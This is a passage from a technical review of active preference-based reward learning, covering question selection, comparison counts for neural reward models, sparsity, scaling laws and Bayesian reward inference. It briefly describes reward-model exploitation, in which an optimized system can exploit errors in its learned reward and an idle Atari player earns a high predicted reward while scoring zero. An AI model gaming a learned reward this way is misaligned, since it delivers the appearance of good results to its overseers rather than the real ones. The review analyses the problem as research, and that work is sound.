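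Sadigh and colleagues select each question by the share of the probability that its answer is expected to eliminate, a measure called volume removal. They search all the trajectories the robot could perform rather than a prepared list. In a driving simulation, their method found the desired reward function in fewer rounds than methods that chose questions passively or from a list. They also ran a study with human participants.

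In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) found a flaw in volume removal. The table shows volume removal applied to three possible first questions about the mug.

| Difference between A and B | Chance of A under the three samples | Expected volume removed | Information gain, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 3 units further away, B 3 units faster | 0.95, 0.50, 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
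| A 0.1 units further away, B 0.1 units faster | 0.52, 0.50, 0.48 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.5 | 0 |

Volume removal can't distinguish these questions, since its score depends only on how uncertain the overall prediction is. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question comparing two identical trajectories always gets the highest possible score. They conclude that the method works in practice only because the search usually gets stuck on another question before reaching this useless one.

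Information gain avoids the problem and, as Bıyık and colleagues point out, also favours questions the person can answer easily. Volume removal, by contrast, may lead a robot to ask whether it should move at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, two speeds that look the same to anyone watching.

Choosing one question at a time also sacrifices less here than in Boutilier's interviews. Two questions that are each useless for a decision can be valuable together, but this can't happen with information gain if each answer depends only on w and chance. Bıyık and colleagues show that, for a finite set of possible questions and ignoring sampling error, choosing questions one at a time yields at least 90% as much information as the best possible sequence if 2.3 times as many are asked. They also derive a rule for ending the interview when the expected value of another answer no longer exceeds its cost.

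In simulations, learning was faster with information gain than with volume removal. People who answered questions about simulated tasks and about a real Fetch robot, which has an arm on a wheeled base, said the questions chosen using information gain were easier.

Finding a good question takes computing time, and the person may have to wait. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, generate several questions at once. This shortens the wait, but later questions in a batch can't be based on the answers to earlier ones. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) instead gets more information from each question by also asking about the features. In simulations, this led to faster learning than comparisons alone, and a laboratory study then applied it to driving styles.

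### What five answers leave undetermined

When there are two features and the person never makes mistakes, a few comparisons reveal a lot about w. Her choices depend only on the direction of w, which can be anywhere on a circle. Each answer to a well-chosen comparison halves the range of possible directions, so five answers narrow it from 360 degrees to about 11.

Each answer is informative about w only along one direction, given by the difference between the two trajectories. With eight features, five answers cover at most five directions, so at least three of the eight dimensions remain as uncertain as they were under the prior, however well the questions are chosen.

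Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, start from demonstrations, as some earlier researchers had. But people can't attend to everything while they teach. Someone guiding a robot that is carrying a cup of coffee may keep it away from the laptop but forget about the person sitting nearby. The posterior can then be confident but wrong about how much distance from the person matters, and the first few comparisons go towards correcting that error.

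Merker and colleagues therefore divide the features into three groups before asking any questions. A statistical test on the demonstrations separates features that they covered well from those they left unclear. A language model identifies irrelevant features, such as the distance to an apple, by judging each feature ten times. The new prior keeps what the demonstrations showed about the well-covered features, is flat for the unclear ones, and holds the weights of the irrelevant ones near zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty is then about the unclear features, so ordinary information gain selects questions about them.

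Merker and colleagues tested this on two simulated tasks in which a robot arm carries a utensil or a cup of coffee. Each task had four relevant features and four distractors, and each run began with ten demonstrations that left one or two of the relevant features unclear. They measured the true reward of the trajectories that the learned reward function ranked highest. Averaged over all 20 combinations of task and unclear features, the new prior beat standard active learning by 13.0% after five comparisons and 11.3% after ten. The largest difference, 30.8%, was for one combination after four comparisons, so the averages better indicate what to expect.

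Before each question, the robot also tells the person which feature is unclear and asks her to concentrate on it. In simulations where only one feature was unclear, these explanations helped for the first few questions, but performance then declined. If she considers only the distance to the person, the robot can't learn from her answers how much that distance matters compared with keeping the cup upright.

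In the user study, 12 participants each answered 80 comparisons, ten for each combination of two tasks and four conditions. The new prior and the explanations each improved the learned reward significantly, and the two together worked best. Explanations also reduced reported workload from about 25 to about 17 on a 100-point scale. They did not significantly affect which condition people preferred, and some participants disliked having to focus on one feature when they wanted to balance several.

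With the standard prior, explanations helped real people but eventually made performance worse in simulation. The simulated person weighed all the features correctly even without an explanation. Real people probably don't, so directing their attention has a benefit that the simulation couldn't show.

The study tests communication more than discovery of what someone wants, because Merker and colleagues told participants the task's four goals, showed them examples of good trajectories and then measured how well the robot recovered those goals. The demonstrations came from a simulated teacher, and the program was already given the feature that was unclear. Errors in identifying that feature would carry over into the prior.

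### Are linear rewards too simple?

A weighted sum of features seems crude for most real tasks. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues write in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* that some methods require a rigid form, such as a linear reward over fixed features, while more flexible ones need enormous amounts of data. As a compromise, they model the reward with a Gaussian process and actively choose which questions to ask, though someone still has to supply a suitable kernel.

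The other reply is that a reward can be linear in its features without being linear in what the robot measures. Blood glucose is dangerous when it is too high or too low, so a single weight on the reading can't represent the risk, but a single weight is enough if the risk itself is a feature.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) introduces EARS, a method based on this idea. Two copies of a language model first discuss the task, one as a stakeholder and the other as a facilitator. They produce a short list of features, written as code, with a plausible range for each. EARS then learns a weight for each feature from comparisons between imagined trajectories, which are lists of feature values. In a pandemic, for example, someone might compare few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown with more cases under looser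 rules. Nobody has to try either policy. To make the choice easier, the two options differ in at most two features.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on pandemic policy, insulin dosing and motorway traffic, with two goals for each. Several of the true reward functions were non-linear. They scored each learned reward function by rank correlation, which is 1 if the function orders all the trajectories correctly and about 0 if it orders them at random.

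| Method, insulin dosing | First goal | Second goal |
|---|---|---|
| Weights learned for the features EARS designed | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Weights learned for the raw measurements | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| Language model writes the reward function from a detailed description | 0.21 | 0.84 |

The first two rows both use a weighted sum and differ only in their features, so the choice of features evidently matters a great deal. The third row shows that a good description can sometimes replace the comparisons, though not reliably. EARS also needed far fewer comparisons than a neural network trained on real trajectories, but the two methods used different features as well as different kinds of model, so we can't credit the linear form alone.

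There are two reasons for caution. EARS used 1,000 or 2,000 comparisons, which all came from simulated users or, in other tests, a language model. The true reward functions apply only to real trajectories, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had to fit a second function to judge the imagined ones. They fitted it to the same trajectories they later used for scoring, which may have inflated the results. It is still unclear whether people can sensibly compare imagined trajectories, some of which are physically impossible.

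Neither reply removes the limits of a weighted sum. Someone might mind a mug near her laptop only when the mug is full, and a weighted sum can represent this only with a feature that combines the mug's fullness with its distance from the laptop. Adding a combined feature for every pair of features would increase the number of weights from eight to 36, far too many to determine from a handful of answers.

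A feature can also measure slightly the wrong thing. Merker and colleagues tried their method on a real robot carrying a knife through a kitchen. One feature was the distance from the stove, measured to the centre of the cooktop, so the robot's hand could pass close to the stove's edge and still appear well clear of it. More comparisons would make the weight on that distance more precise but would not correct how the distance is measured.

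## Why neural reward models need so many comparisons, from 2017

In all the methods so far, someone described the options in advance, with a list of attributes, a kernel or a set of robot features. From 2017, researchers trained neural networks to predict people's choices directly from video game screens, robot movements and text, so nobody had to choose the features.

Neural reward models greatly increased the number of comparisons needed. A neural network can represent an enormous range of reward functions, and if nobody narrows that range beforehand, the comparisons have to do it. The number required grows roughly in proportion to the number of independent ways the reward function could vary. The rule of thumb that a reward model needs "over a hundred" comparisons is therefore about right for some models, but far too high or far too low for others.

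### How many comparisons researchers have used

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and trained a network to predict which clip they would prefer. The robot or game player then learned by trial and error to get high scores from this network. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the idea to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Lee, Smith and Abbeel applied it to harder robot tasks in 2021 with an algorithm called PEBBLE.

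| Task | Comparisons | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| One simulated robot task, 2017 | about 700 | People |
| One Atari game, 2017 | about 5,500 | People |
| Continuing a text in a chosen style, 2019 | 5,000 | People |
| Summarising articles, 2019 | 60,000 | People |
| Opening a drawer with PEBBLE, 2021 | 25,000 | A program that knew the true reward |

*Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) reports the PEBBLE figure, and says some other tasks took up to 50,000 answers. At five seconds each, 25,000 answers would take a person about 35 hours. PEBBLE already chooses informative comparisons, so bad questions can't fully explain why it needs so many. After training on ten related tasks, Hejna and Sadigh's method needed about a twentieth as many, but a twentieth of 25,000 is still 1,250.

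Researchers chose these totals, and may have collected more comparisons than they needed. With robots, a person also has to keep answering questions as the robot's behaviour changes, because she can't judge where it puts a block until it has learned to pick the block up. In theory, the number of questions needn't grow with the number of attempts the robot makes. Wang, Liu and Jin, in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove this for a procedure that asks about a trajectory only if the reward functions still under consideration give it different values. The number of questions this procedure asks depends on how complex the set of possible reward functions is.

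Scoring a language model's answers is difficult because almost every answer is new. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts this with a public ranking of chatbots, which used more than 1.7 million comparisons to rank 130 models. Each chatbot took part in over 26,000 comparisons on average, enough to give it a reliable score of its own. In a typical dataset for a reward model, each text appears in only one comparison, so the reward model has to learn from what different texts have in common. It does this through embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text.

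### Preference training on a few hundred pairs

Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, tested preference training with much smaller datasets. They used GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They first trained it to continue Shakespeare's sonnets from their first three lines, then applied direct preference optimisation to pairs of continuations, with Shakespeare's marked as preferred and GPT-2's as rejected.

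| Preference pairs | Different sonnets | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 65 | 0.28 |
| 97 | 97 | 0.19 |
| 325 | 65 | 0 |

The score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short sequences of letters a continuation shares with the original. GPT-2 scored between 41 and 42 before preference training. Repeating the evaluation with different random seeds moved the score by about 0.28, so the gains were no bigger than chance variation. Training on the 325 pairs gave the worst result, probably because they reused 65 sonnets with five rejected versions of each, which made them less varied than 325 pairs from different sonnets.

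This is weak evidence about how a modern model would learn one reader's taste. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and it had trained on sonnets before it trained on any pairs. No person made the comparisons, and the score measures resemblance to Shakespeare rather than what a reader might enjoy. Feng and Yang conclude that preference training may become effective only with larger models and more data.

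A second experiment, with ordinary labels instead of comparisons, suggests what goes wrong. GPT-2 learned from 2,830 examples to judge whether two questions meant the same thing. It practically memorised them, as its loss, a measure of error, was 0.033 on those examples and 0.770 on new ones.

### Why a perfect fit can mean nothing

A model with many features can easily memorise a few examples. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of d features, as in the last layer of a typical reward model. Each comparison gives d differences between the two options, one per feature. The model fits an answer if the weighted sum of these differences has the right sign.

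If there are no more comparisons than features, the model can almost always fit every answer perfectly, even if the person chose each one by tossing a coin. Fitting n answers means solving n equations with d unknown weights, which is possible whenever n is at most d, unless some comparisons duplicate or combine others.

In 1965, the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out the chance that some set of weights fits every answer when the answers are random and there are more comparisons than features. For n comparisons and d features, it equals the chance of getting fewer than d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. With two features and three comparisons, this is the chance of fewer than two heads in two tosses, or 0.75, so the model can fit six of the eight possible sets of answers. With twice as many comparisons as features, the chance is exactly 0.5. The table shows how quickly the chance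 changes around that point for a model with 50 features.

| Comparisons | Chance of fitting random answers perfectly |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1 |
| 80 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.50 |
| 120 | 0.03 |

So with 50 features, it takes roughly a hundred or more comparisons before a perfect fit is evidence of anything. With the 4,096 features in a medium-sized language model's embeddings, it takes 8,192.

Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to features amounts to logistic regression, where Emmanuel Candès and Pragya Sur later found the same threshold. If a model can fit every answer, maximum likelihood has no finite estimate, as with the player who won all five games. They showed that with many features and random answers, a finite estimate exists only with more than about two comparisons per feature. Answers that reflect real preferences are easier to fit than random ones, so a finite estimate requires even more comparisons.

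A model that fits the comparisons perfectly below the threshold may still have learned something, because the true weights often fit them too. But infinitely many other weights also fit, and they predict different preferences for new pairs. The model's starting weights and training procedure determine which weights it ends up with, so they act as a prior, though nobody chose them to describe what people want.

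### Comparisons per dimension

An explicit prior avoids infinite estimates. To see how much a model would learn if it used one properly, suppose that before the first answer, each of the d weights has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/d. Guessing zero for every weight then gives an expected total squared error of 1, whatever d is. Suppose also that the two options differ on each feature by an amount drawn from a standard normal distribution.

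It is easiest to work with precision, which is one over the variance. Each weight starts with a precision of d. If a person chooses the first option with probability p, one comparison adds about p(1 − p) times the squared difference on a feature to the precision of that feature's weight. When the odds are nearly even, p(1 − p) is about 1/4, and the squared difference averages 1. So n comparisons raise the precision to about d + n/4. The remaining variance of each weight is one over this, and adding up all d weights gives

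expected squared error ≈ d / (d + n/4) = 4 / (4 + n/d)

The error depends only on the number of comparisons per dimension, n/d. With 100 comparisons in 20 dimensions, n/d is 5 and the error falls from 1 to 0.44. Fifteen comparisons in three dimensions give the same error. In 4,096 dimensions, 100 comparisons reduce the error only to 0.994.

We can also convert the error into accuracy, meaning how often the model would correctly identify which of two new options has the higher true reward. Under the same assumptions, this is

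accuracy ≈ 1/2 + arctan(√(n/4d)) / π

| Comparisons | 3 dimensions | 20 dimensions | 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 61% | 51% |
| 30 | 82% | 67% | 51% |
| 100 | 89% | 77% | 52% |
| 300 | 94% | 85% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 91% | 58% |

These predictions come from a simple model and are probably a few points too high, because answers are often more predictable than the formula assumes and so give less information. With many dimensions and five comparisons per dimension, a more careful calculation gives an error a little over 0.5 instead of 0.44. The table also measures how often the model picks the option with the higher true reward. The person's own answers would be noisier, so even a model that knew her reward function perfectly would match only about 68% of them.

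Few measurements are available to test the low end of the table. Most studies of reward models for text start with at least several hundred comparisons. In a simulation in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026), a small network learned rewards for 16 items, each described by 128 numbers. Its predicted choice probabilities were off by an average of 6.9 percentage points after 128 comparisons, the same after 512, and 2.8 after 131,072.

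The formula reaches 75% accuracy at exactly four comparisons per dimension. The laptops with eight part-worths would need 32 comparisons. "Over a hundred" is correct for a model with about 25 dimensions and no outside information about the person. A linear model on 4,096 features would need over 16,000, which is within the range of production datasets. If the person will answer only 20 questions, the model can have about five dimensions.

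Other theoretical work finds the same dependence on the number of features, d. Kadıoğlu, Tian and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons* that a number of comparisons proportional to d is enough to learn a linear reward over a given collection of items, even when the same items appear in several comparisons. Earlier proofs had ignored the statistical dependence that this reuse creates.

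Guarantees for networks that can represent non-linear rewards are much weaker. In the bound that Sun and colleagues derive, the error shrinks with the number of comparisons roughly as

n^(−s / (s + d))

where s depends on how smooth the reward function is. With s = 4, halving the bound takes 3.4 times as many comparisons in three dimensions, 64 times as many in 20, and more than 10³⁰⁰ times as many in 4,096. Real networks clearly learn much faster than this. The bound has to cover every smooth function of the embedding, including ones far stranger than anything a person is likely to want.

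### Does pre-training remove the problem?

Counting parameters may overstate how many comparisons a pre-trained network needs, because the network may have far fewer effective dimensions than parameters. It has already learned to represent tone, topic and length, and a new reward function probably depends on those rather than on arbitrary combinations of its parameters. Kadıoğlu and colleagues cite earlier work that seems to support this. A network with 5.9 million parameters learned from comparisons among 80 images and reached an AUC of 0.92 on new images, meaning that it would rank a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one 92% of the time. By the counting argument, a model with millions of free directions should have learned almost nothing. However, 80 images form 3,160 pairs, so the network may have learned from many comparisons.

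The formula assumed that all directions are equally uncertain, which gives a total error of 0.994 after 100 comparisons in a 4,096-dimensional space. If ten directions instead hold 90% of the initial uncertainty and the others share the remaining 10%, the same calculation gives a total error of about 0.38. Almost all of the reduction comes from learning about those ten directions.

The number of directions that matter in a real network has to be measured. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) reports adjusting a pre-trained model with over 100 million parameters along only 200 random directions. On a test of whether two sentences meant the same thing, the model reached 90% of the performance it had when every parameter was adjusted. If a reward function also had 200 effective dimensions, four comparisons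 per dimension would come to 800.

Pukdee and colleagues provide another rough check of the formula. They trained one linear layer on 4,096-dimensional embeddings from Llama-3.1-8B, using 10,000 comparisons, and their best reward model reached 82% accuracy. The formula predicts 71% for 4,096 dimensions and 82% for about 1,000. This suggests that the embeddings have fewer than 4,096 effective dimensions, but the accuracy may also be higher because the answers were more reliable than the formula assumes.

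So the reply is right that a model with eight billion parameters doesn't need billions of comparisons. But a few hundred effective dimensions are still far too many to learn from 20 answers, and even the favourable example with ten directions used 100 comparisons. Pre-training narrows the range of reward functions to those that depend on meaningful properties of the text, but the model still has to learn which of those properties this person cares about.

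### Rewards that depend on a few features

Perhaps most of the properties don't matter to her. Someone choosing a phone may care only about its price, camera and interface. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, study what a model gains by assuming that only k of the d weights differ from zero, without knowing which ones. The best guaranteed error then falls from the order of d/n to

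k log(d/k) / n

If she cares about three of 2,048 features, k log(d/k) is about 20, roughly a hundredth of d. These expressions leave out constants, so they show how the difficulty grows but not how many comparisons are needed. They also describe error on the pairs she has already compared, and predicting her choices on new pairs may be harder.

The logarithm comes from having to find the right features. There are about 1.4 billion ways to choose three features out of 2,048, and each answer supplies at most one bit, so identifying the three takes at least 31 answers, even if she never makes a mistake. That is not counting the answers needed to estimate how much each feature matters to her. Sparsity greatly reduces the number of comparisons needed, but without some idea of which features are likely to matter, it isn't enough for someone who will answer only 20 questions.

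Trying every possible set of features would take far too long. Yao and colleagues instead penalise the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which pushes many of them to zero or close to it. The penalty is equivalent to a prior with a sharp peak at zero. They show that the method's error is close to the best possible if the features aren't too strongly correlated.

They tested the penalty on the last layer of a reward model based on Llama-3.2-1B, whose embeddings have 2,048 features. The comparisons came from two public datasets. With 800 comparisons, the model used 4.2% to 4.5% of the features, or about 90. With 3,200, it used 7.2% to 7.5%, or about 150. Accuracy was at least 3% higher than without the penalty. When they trained the whole network instead of only the last layer, the gain was 0.9%.

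As the data grow, the model can detect weaker effects and uses more features, so 90 may not be the true number of features that matter. These datasets also combine the judgements of many people, who may care about different things. One person's preferences could be simpler, but the experiment doesn't test that.

### Which pairs people compare

A reward model can learn much more from one dataset than from another of the same size. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them all on the same pairs, using another reward model's judgements as the correct answers.

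| Training data | Connectivity to the test data (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, mostly about safety | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, mostly about safety | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP, posts from an online forum | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback, general instructions | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The test pairs also came from UltraFeedback, which gave that dataset an advantage. The middle column shows what Pukdee and colleagues call connectivity. For any two possible reward functions, we divide how much they differ on the training pairs by how much they differ on the test options. Connectivity is the lowest such ratio. When it is low, two reward functions can predict nearly the same answers in training but rank the test options differently, and the training data can hardly distinguish them.

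For a linear reward, low connectivity means the training pairs barely differ in some direction. Connectivity is exactly zero in the earlier robot example because five questions couldn't cover eight features.

The other factor is the margin, the difference in true reward between two options. A model can get the order right despite a fairly large error if the margin is larger still. Pukdee and colleagues prove a lower limit on accuracy, which for any chosen threshold m is

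(share of test pairs with a margin of at least m) − (a constant × the complexity of the model) / (m² × connectivity)

The complexity term here falls as the number of comparisons grows. In the simulations, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Changing the pairs to raise connectivity helped when margins were large but made no difference when they were small.

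Sun and colleagues recommend comparing options with fairly similar rewards, which seems to conflict with this. When one option is much better, the answer is nearly certain, so the size of the gap is hard to estimate. But they want to measure the gap, while Pukdee and colleagues want to get the order right. Neither extreme worked well in the simulations. When the losing option was nearly always very bad or nearly always very good, connectivity was low because the comparisons covered only part of the range.

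### How much reward M comparisons can buy

Learning a reward function is usually only a means to better results. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much M comparisons can improve a system's responses, however the system uses them.

They suppose that the rewards of possible responses are independent and follow a bell-shaped distribution with standard deviation σ. A comparison involves two responses, so M comparisons can cover at most 2M of them. The system knows nothing about any other response, and the most it can gain is what it would get by always picking the best response it has information about. The best of N random draws from a bell curve is at most about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean, which grows very slowly. If only a share p of responses is suitable for a given prompt, the gain is at most

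σ √(2 log(1 + 2pM))

| Comparisons | Maximum gain if every response is suitable | Maximum gain if one in 1,000 is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.19σ | 0.14σ |
| 20 | 2.73σ | 0.28σ |
| 1,000 | 3.90σ | 1.48σ |
| 300,000 | 5.16σ | 3.58σ |

The gain also can't exceed σ√(2K), where K measures how far the system moves from its original behaviour. Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow roughly as log(pM). If it grows faster, the system risks exploiting errors in its reward model, and its true reward can fall. A system trained on only a few comparisons should therefore change its behaviour only a little.

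To test the theory, they trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then used each model to choose the best of up to 8,192 responses to new prompts, and measured the true reward of its choices. For the smallest model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak reward, compared with 80.3% for √M. But log M explained 99.0%, and fit slightly better than √(log M) when the answers were noisy. The experiments give good evidence that returns diminish quickly, and weaker evidence for the exact formula.

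All the answers came from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, so it is unclear whether people's answers would produce the same curve. The smallest dataset had 600 comparisons, 30 times as many as one person is likely to give. The theory also assumes that knowing one response's reward doesn't help predict any other's, whereas Gaussian-process methods assume it does.

Small numbers of comparisons look surprisingly effective in the first column of the table, partly because picking one good response is much easier than learning a reward function. Suppose someone has six draft replies to an email. If she answers consistently, five comparisons in a knockout tournament find the best one, which on average will be 1.27 standard deviations better than a draft picked at random. She doesn't need a reward model or any features for this. But the tournament doesn't help the system with her next email unless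 it also has some information about what made the winner better.

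## Bayesian uncertainty for neural reward models, from 2019

Training a neural reward model normally produces one set of weights, even when many others would fit the same comparisons. A Bayesian version keeps many sets, each with a probability, so it can distinguish what the comparisons established about the reward from what is still uncertain. The obstacle is computation, because Ramachandran and Amir's sampler has to solve a planning problem for every reward function it tries. In a video game, solving each of those problems means training a new player from scratch.

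Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, avoided the planning by comparing whole recordings of play. To test a candidate reward function, the program only has to add up the function's rewards over each of two recordings and check whether the preferred one has the higher total. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, developed this into Bayesian reward extrapolation (Bayesian REX).

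### Sampling only the last layer

Bayesian REX starts with 12 recordings of an Atari game, none showing very good play. Brown and colleagues labelled all 66 pairs of recordings using the true game scores, not human judgments. A person ranking the recordings by eye would need to make at least 29 comparisons.

First, a network learns to summarise each screen as 64 numbers, which serve as features. It trains on the 66 comparisons and on four tasks that need no labels: inferring which action the player took between two screens, predicting the next screen, estimating how far apart in time two screens are, and reconstructing a screen from its features. Training on both the comparisons and the tasks worked better than training on either alone.

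The program then freezes the network and treats the reward of a screen as a weighted sum of the screen's features. The total reward of a recording is w · Φ, where w is the list of 64 weights and Φ is the sum of the features over the recording's screens. The program computes Φ once for each of the 12 recordings and never has to run the network on them again.

Finally, it samples w by Markov chain Monte Carlo. The likelihood of a candidate w is the product, over all 66 pairs, of

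1 / (1 + exp(−β w · (Φ of the better recording − Φ of the worse one)))

Suppose there are two features and two pairs, with feature differences of (2, −1) and (1, 1), and β is 1. The weights (1, 0) give the two answers probabilities of 0.88 and 0.73, for a likelihood of 0.64. The weights (0, 1) give 0.27 and 0.73, for a likelihood of 0.20.

This requires so little arithmetic that a laptop produced 100,000 samples in about five minutes. With the older method, a single sample took more than ten hours on a powerful graphics processor, so 100,000 would take over a century.

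The method is fast because its posterior ignores uncertainty about the 64 features. If they omit something that matters, every sample omits it too. The differences among 12 recordings span at most 11 of the 64 dimensions, so the 66 answers provide no direct information about the other 53. Because the same answers also helped shape the features, the posterior is probably too narrow.

Brown and colleagues trained a player by trial and error, using the average of the sampled reward functions as its reward. The table compares this player with one trained using T-REX, an earlier method that keeps only the reward function that best fits the comparisons.

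| Game | Best recording | Bayesian REX | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 587 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 1,033 |

Bayesian REX beat the best recording in every game, but beat T-REX in only three of the five. It also had the four extra training tasks, so we can't tell how much of its advantage came from the posterior. Training on the most probable reward function instead of the average made little difference in Breakout, but cut the Enduro score to 135.

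### Acting cautiously

The posterior is more clearly useful for judging a policy before anyone relies on it. The program measures the policy's average feature total once and multiplies it by each sampled w, which gives one predicted score per sample. Brown and colleagues use the 5th percentile of these scores as a cautious estimate, since 95% of them are higher.

They tested this with a Beam Rider player that does nothing. Its game runs for almost 100,000 steps until the emulator stops it, so even a tiny predicted reward per step adds up. Its average predicted score was 102.5, the highest of the five players tested, although its true score was zero. Its 5th percentile was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the best ordinary player, so choosing by this cautious estimate instead of the average avoids selecting a useless policy.

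Breakout shows the cost of caution.

| Breakout player | True score | Average prediction | 5th percentile | 5th percentile after two more recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly trained on the true score | 41 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 17.1 |
| Trained on the most probable reward function | 401 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 289.1 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −13.5 |

A system choosing by the 5th percentile would have picked the partly trained player and given up 90% of the available score. The best player had reached the upper rows of bricks, which nobody had reached in the 12 recordings, so the comparisons were consistent with hitting those bricks being bad. Brown and colleagues then added one recording of the best player, ranked above the original 12, and one of the idle player, ranked below them. These two recordings were enough to put the three players in the right order.

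The choice of policy also depends on which cautious rule the system uses. Suppose we have 100 sampled reward functions. One policy is worth 5 under all of them, and another is worth 12 under 92 of them and −20 under the other eight. The second has the higher average, 9.4, but its 5th percentile is −20, so a system that compares 5th percentiles picks the first. If only four samples gave −20, the second policy's 5th percentile would be 12 and the system would pick it, however bad those four values were. A system that compared averages over each policy's worst five samples would still pick the first, because the second's average would be −13.6.

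Brown and colleagues use their bound only to evaluate finished policies. Other researchers have trained policies to do well across a whole posterior, but their methods require solving planning problems repeatedly, which limits them to small tasks. The "95%" also depends on the model's assumptions that the true reward is a weighted sum of the 64 features and that people answer as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts.

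### Laplace approximations, ensembles and epistemic networks

Sampling is one of several ways to approximate a posterior over a network's weights. Laplace's approximation, which Chu and Ghahramani used for Gaussian processes, uses a Gaussian centered on the trained weights, with a spread that matches the posterior's curvature there. Storing this curvature takes one number for every pair of weights, which is almost 17 million numbers for a last layer with 4,096 weights and more than 10¹⁹ for a model with eight billion.

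Low-rank adapters reduce the number of weights to consider. Engineers freeze a large weight matrix and add to it the product of two thin matrices, which they train. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has almost 17 million weights, but an adapter of rank eight has only 65,536. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, note that researchers have already combined adapters with Laplace's approximation for reward models built on language models. The full curvature matrix for one such adapter would still have over four billion entries, so it needs further approximation.

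This method has a more basic weakness when there are few comparisons. Each answer adds to the curvature in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives it. A network that has memorised its training answers predicts each with near certainty, so the answers add almost no curvature and the width of the Gaussian comes mostly from the prior.

A simpler method is to train an ensemble of reward models, usually about five, from different random starting weights and treat disagreement among them as uncertainty. Five models take five times as much training compute and storage as one. Each is also just a good fit to the data, rather than a sample from a posterior. If they all start from the same pre-trained language model, they may inherit its errors and give similar scores to options that none of them has been trained to score accurately.

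Ian Osband and colleagues developed epistemic neural networks, which imitate a large ensemble with one network. The network takes a random number as an extra input, and each value of that number produces a different reward function. A small add-on to an ordinary network can handle the extra input, so the added computation is modest.

Osband and colleagues emphasise joint predictions, which are predictions about several answers at once. Suppose a reader picks the shorter of two texts with probability either 0.8 or 0.2, and we think both probabilities are equally likely. The chance that she picks the shorter text next time is 0.5, the same as if she didn't care about length. But the chance that she picks it twice in a row is 0.34, compared with 0.25 if she didn't care. Joint predictions therefore let us distinguish our ignorance of her preference from her indifference. Zhou and Biyik leave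 testing epistemic networks on preference data to future work.

### Updating a subspace with a Kalman filter

Zhou and Biyik's own method, PreferenceEKF, assumes that a network needs to vary in only a few directions to fit a person's answers. A small network first trains on eight comparisons, and the program saves 200 snapshots of its weights along the way. The directions in which the weights moved define a subspace with 200 dimensions. Any point z in it corresponds to a full set of weights,

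weights = final snapshot + A z

where A is a fixed matrix built from those directions.

The program then keeps a Gaussian over z and updates it with an extended Kalman filter, a method that engineers use to track moving objects from noisy measurements. After each answer, which counts as 1 if the person picks A and 0 if she picks B,

new mean = old mean + gain × (answer − predicted probability of A)

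The gain is large in directions that are still uncertain and that strongly affect the prediction. The filter also narrows the Gaussian in those directions. It doesn't reprocess old answers, whereas the other methods retrain on the full set each time.

For example, let z be a single number with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the reward gap between A and B be 2z. The predicted probability of A is 0.5. If the person picks A and we use the noise variance of 0.07 that Zhou and Biyik chose, the gain is 1.56, the mean rises to 0.78 and the variance falls to 0.22. Exact Bayesian inference gives a mean of 0.61 and a variance of 0.63, so the filter is overconfident. It assumes the same noise variance for every question, but under Bradley-Terry an answer with probability 0.5 has a variance of 0.25, so the filter treats this answer as more than three times as informative as it is.

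A noise variance of 0.07 is about right when people give the expected answer 92% of the time, which is roughly how reliable Zhou and Biyik's simulated users were. They report that performance depended heavily on the noise settings. With some combinations, predictions improved for a few answers and then steadily got worse. Finding good settings requires testing them on extra comparisons, which someone who answers only 20 questions can't provide.

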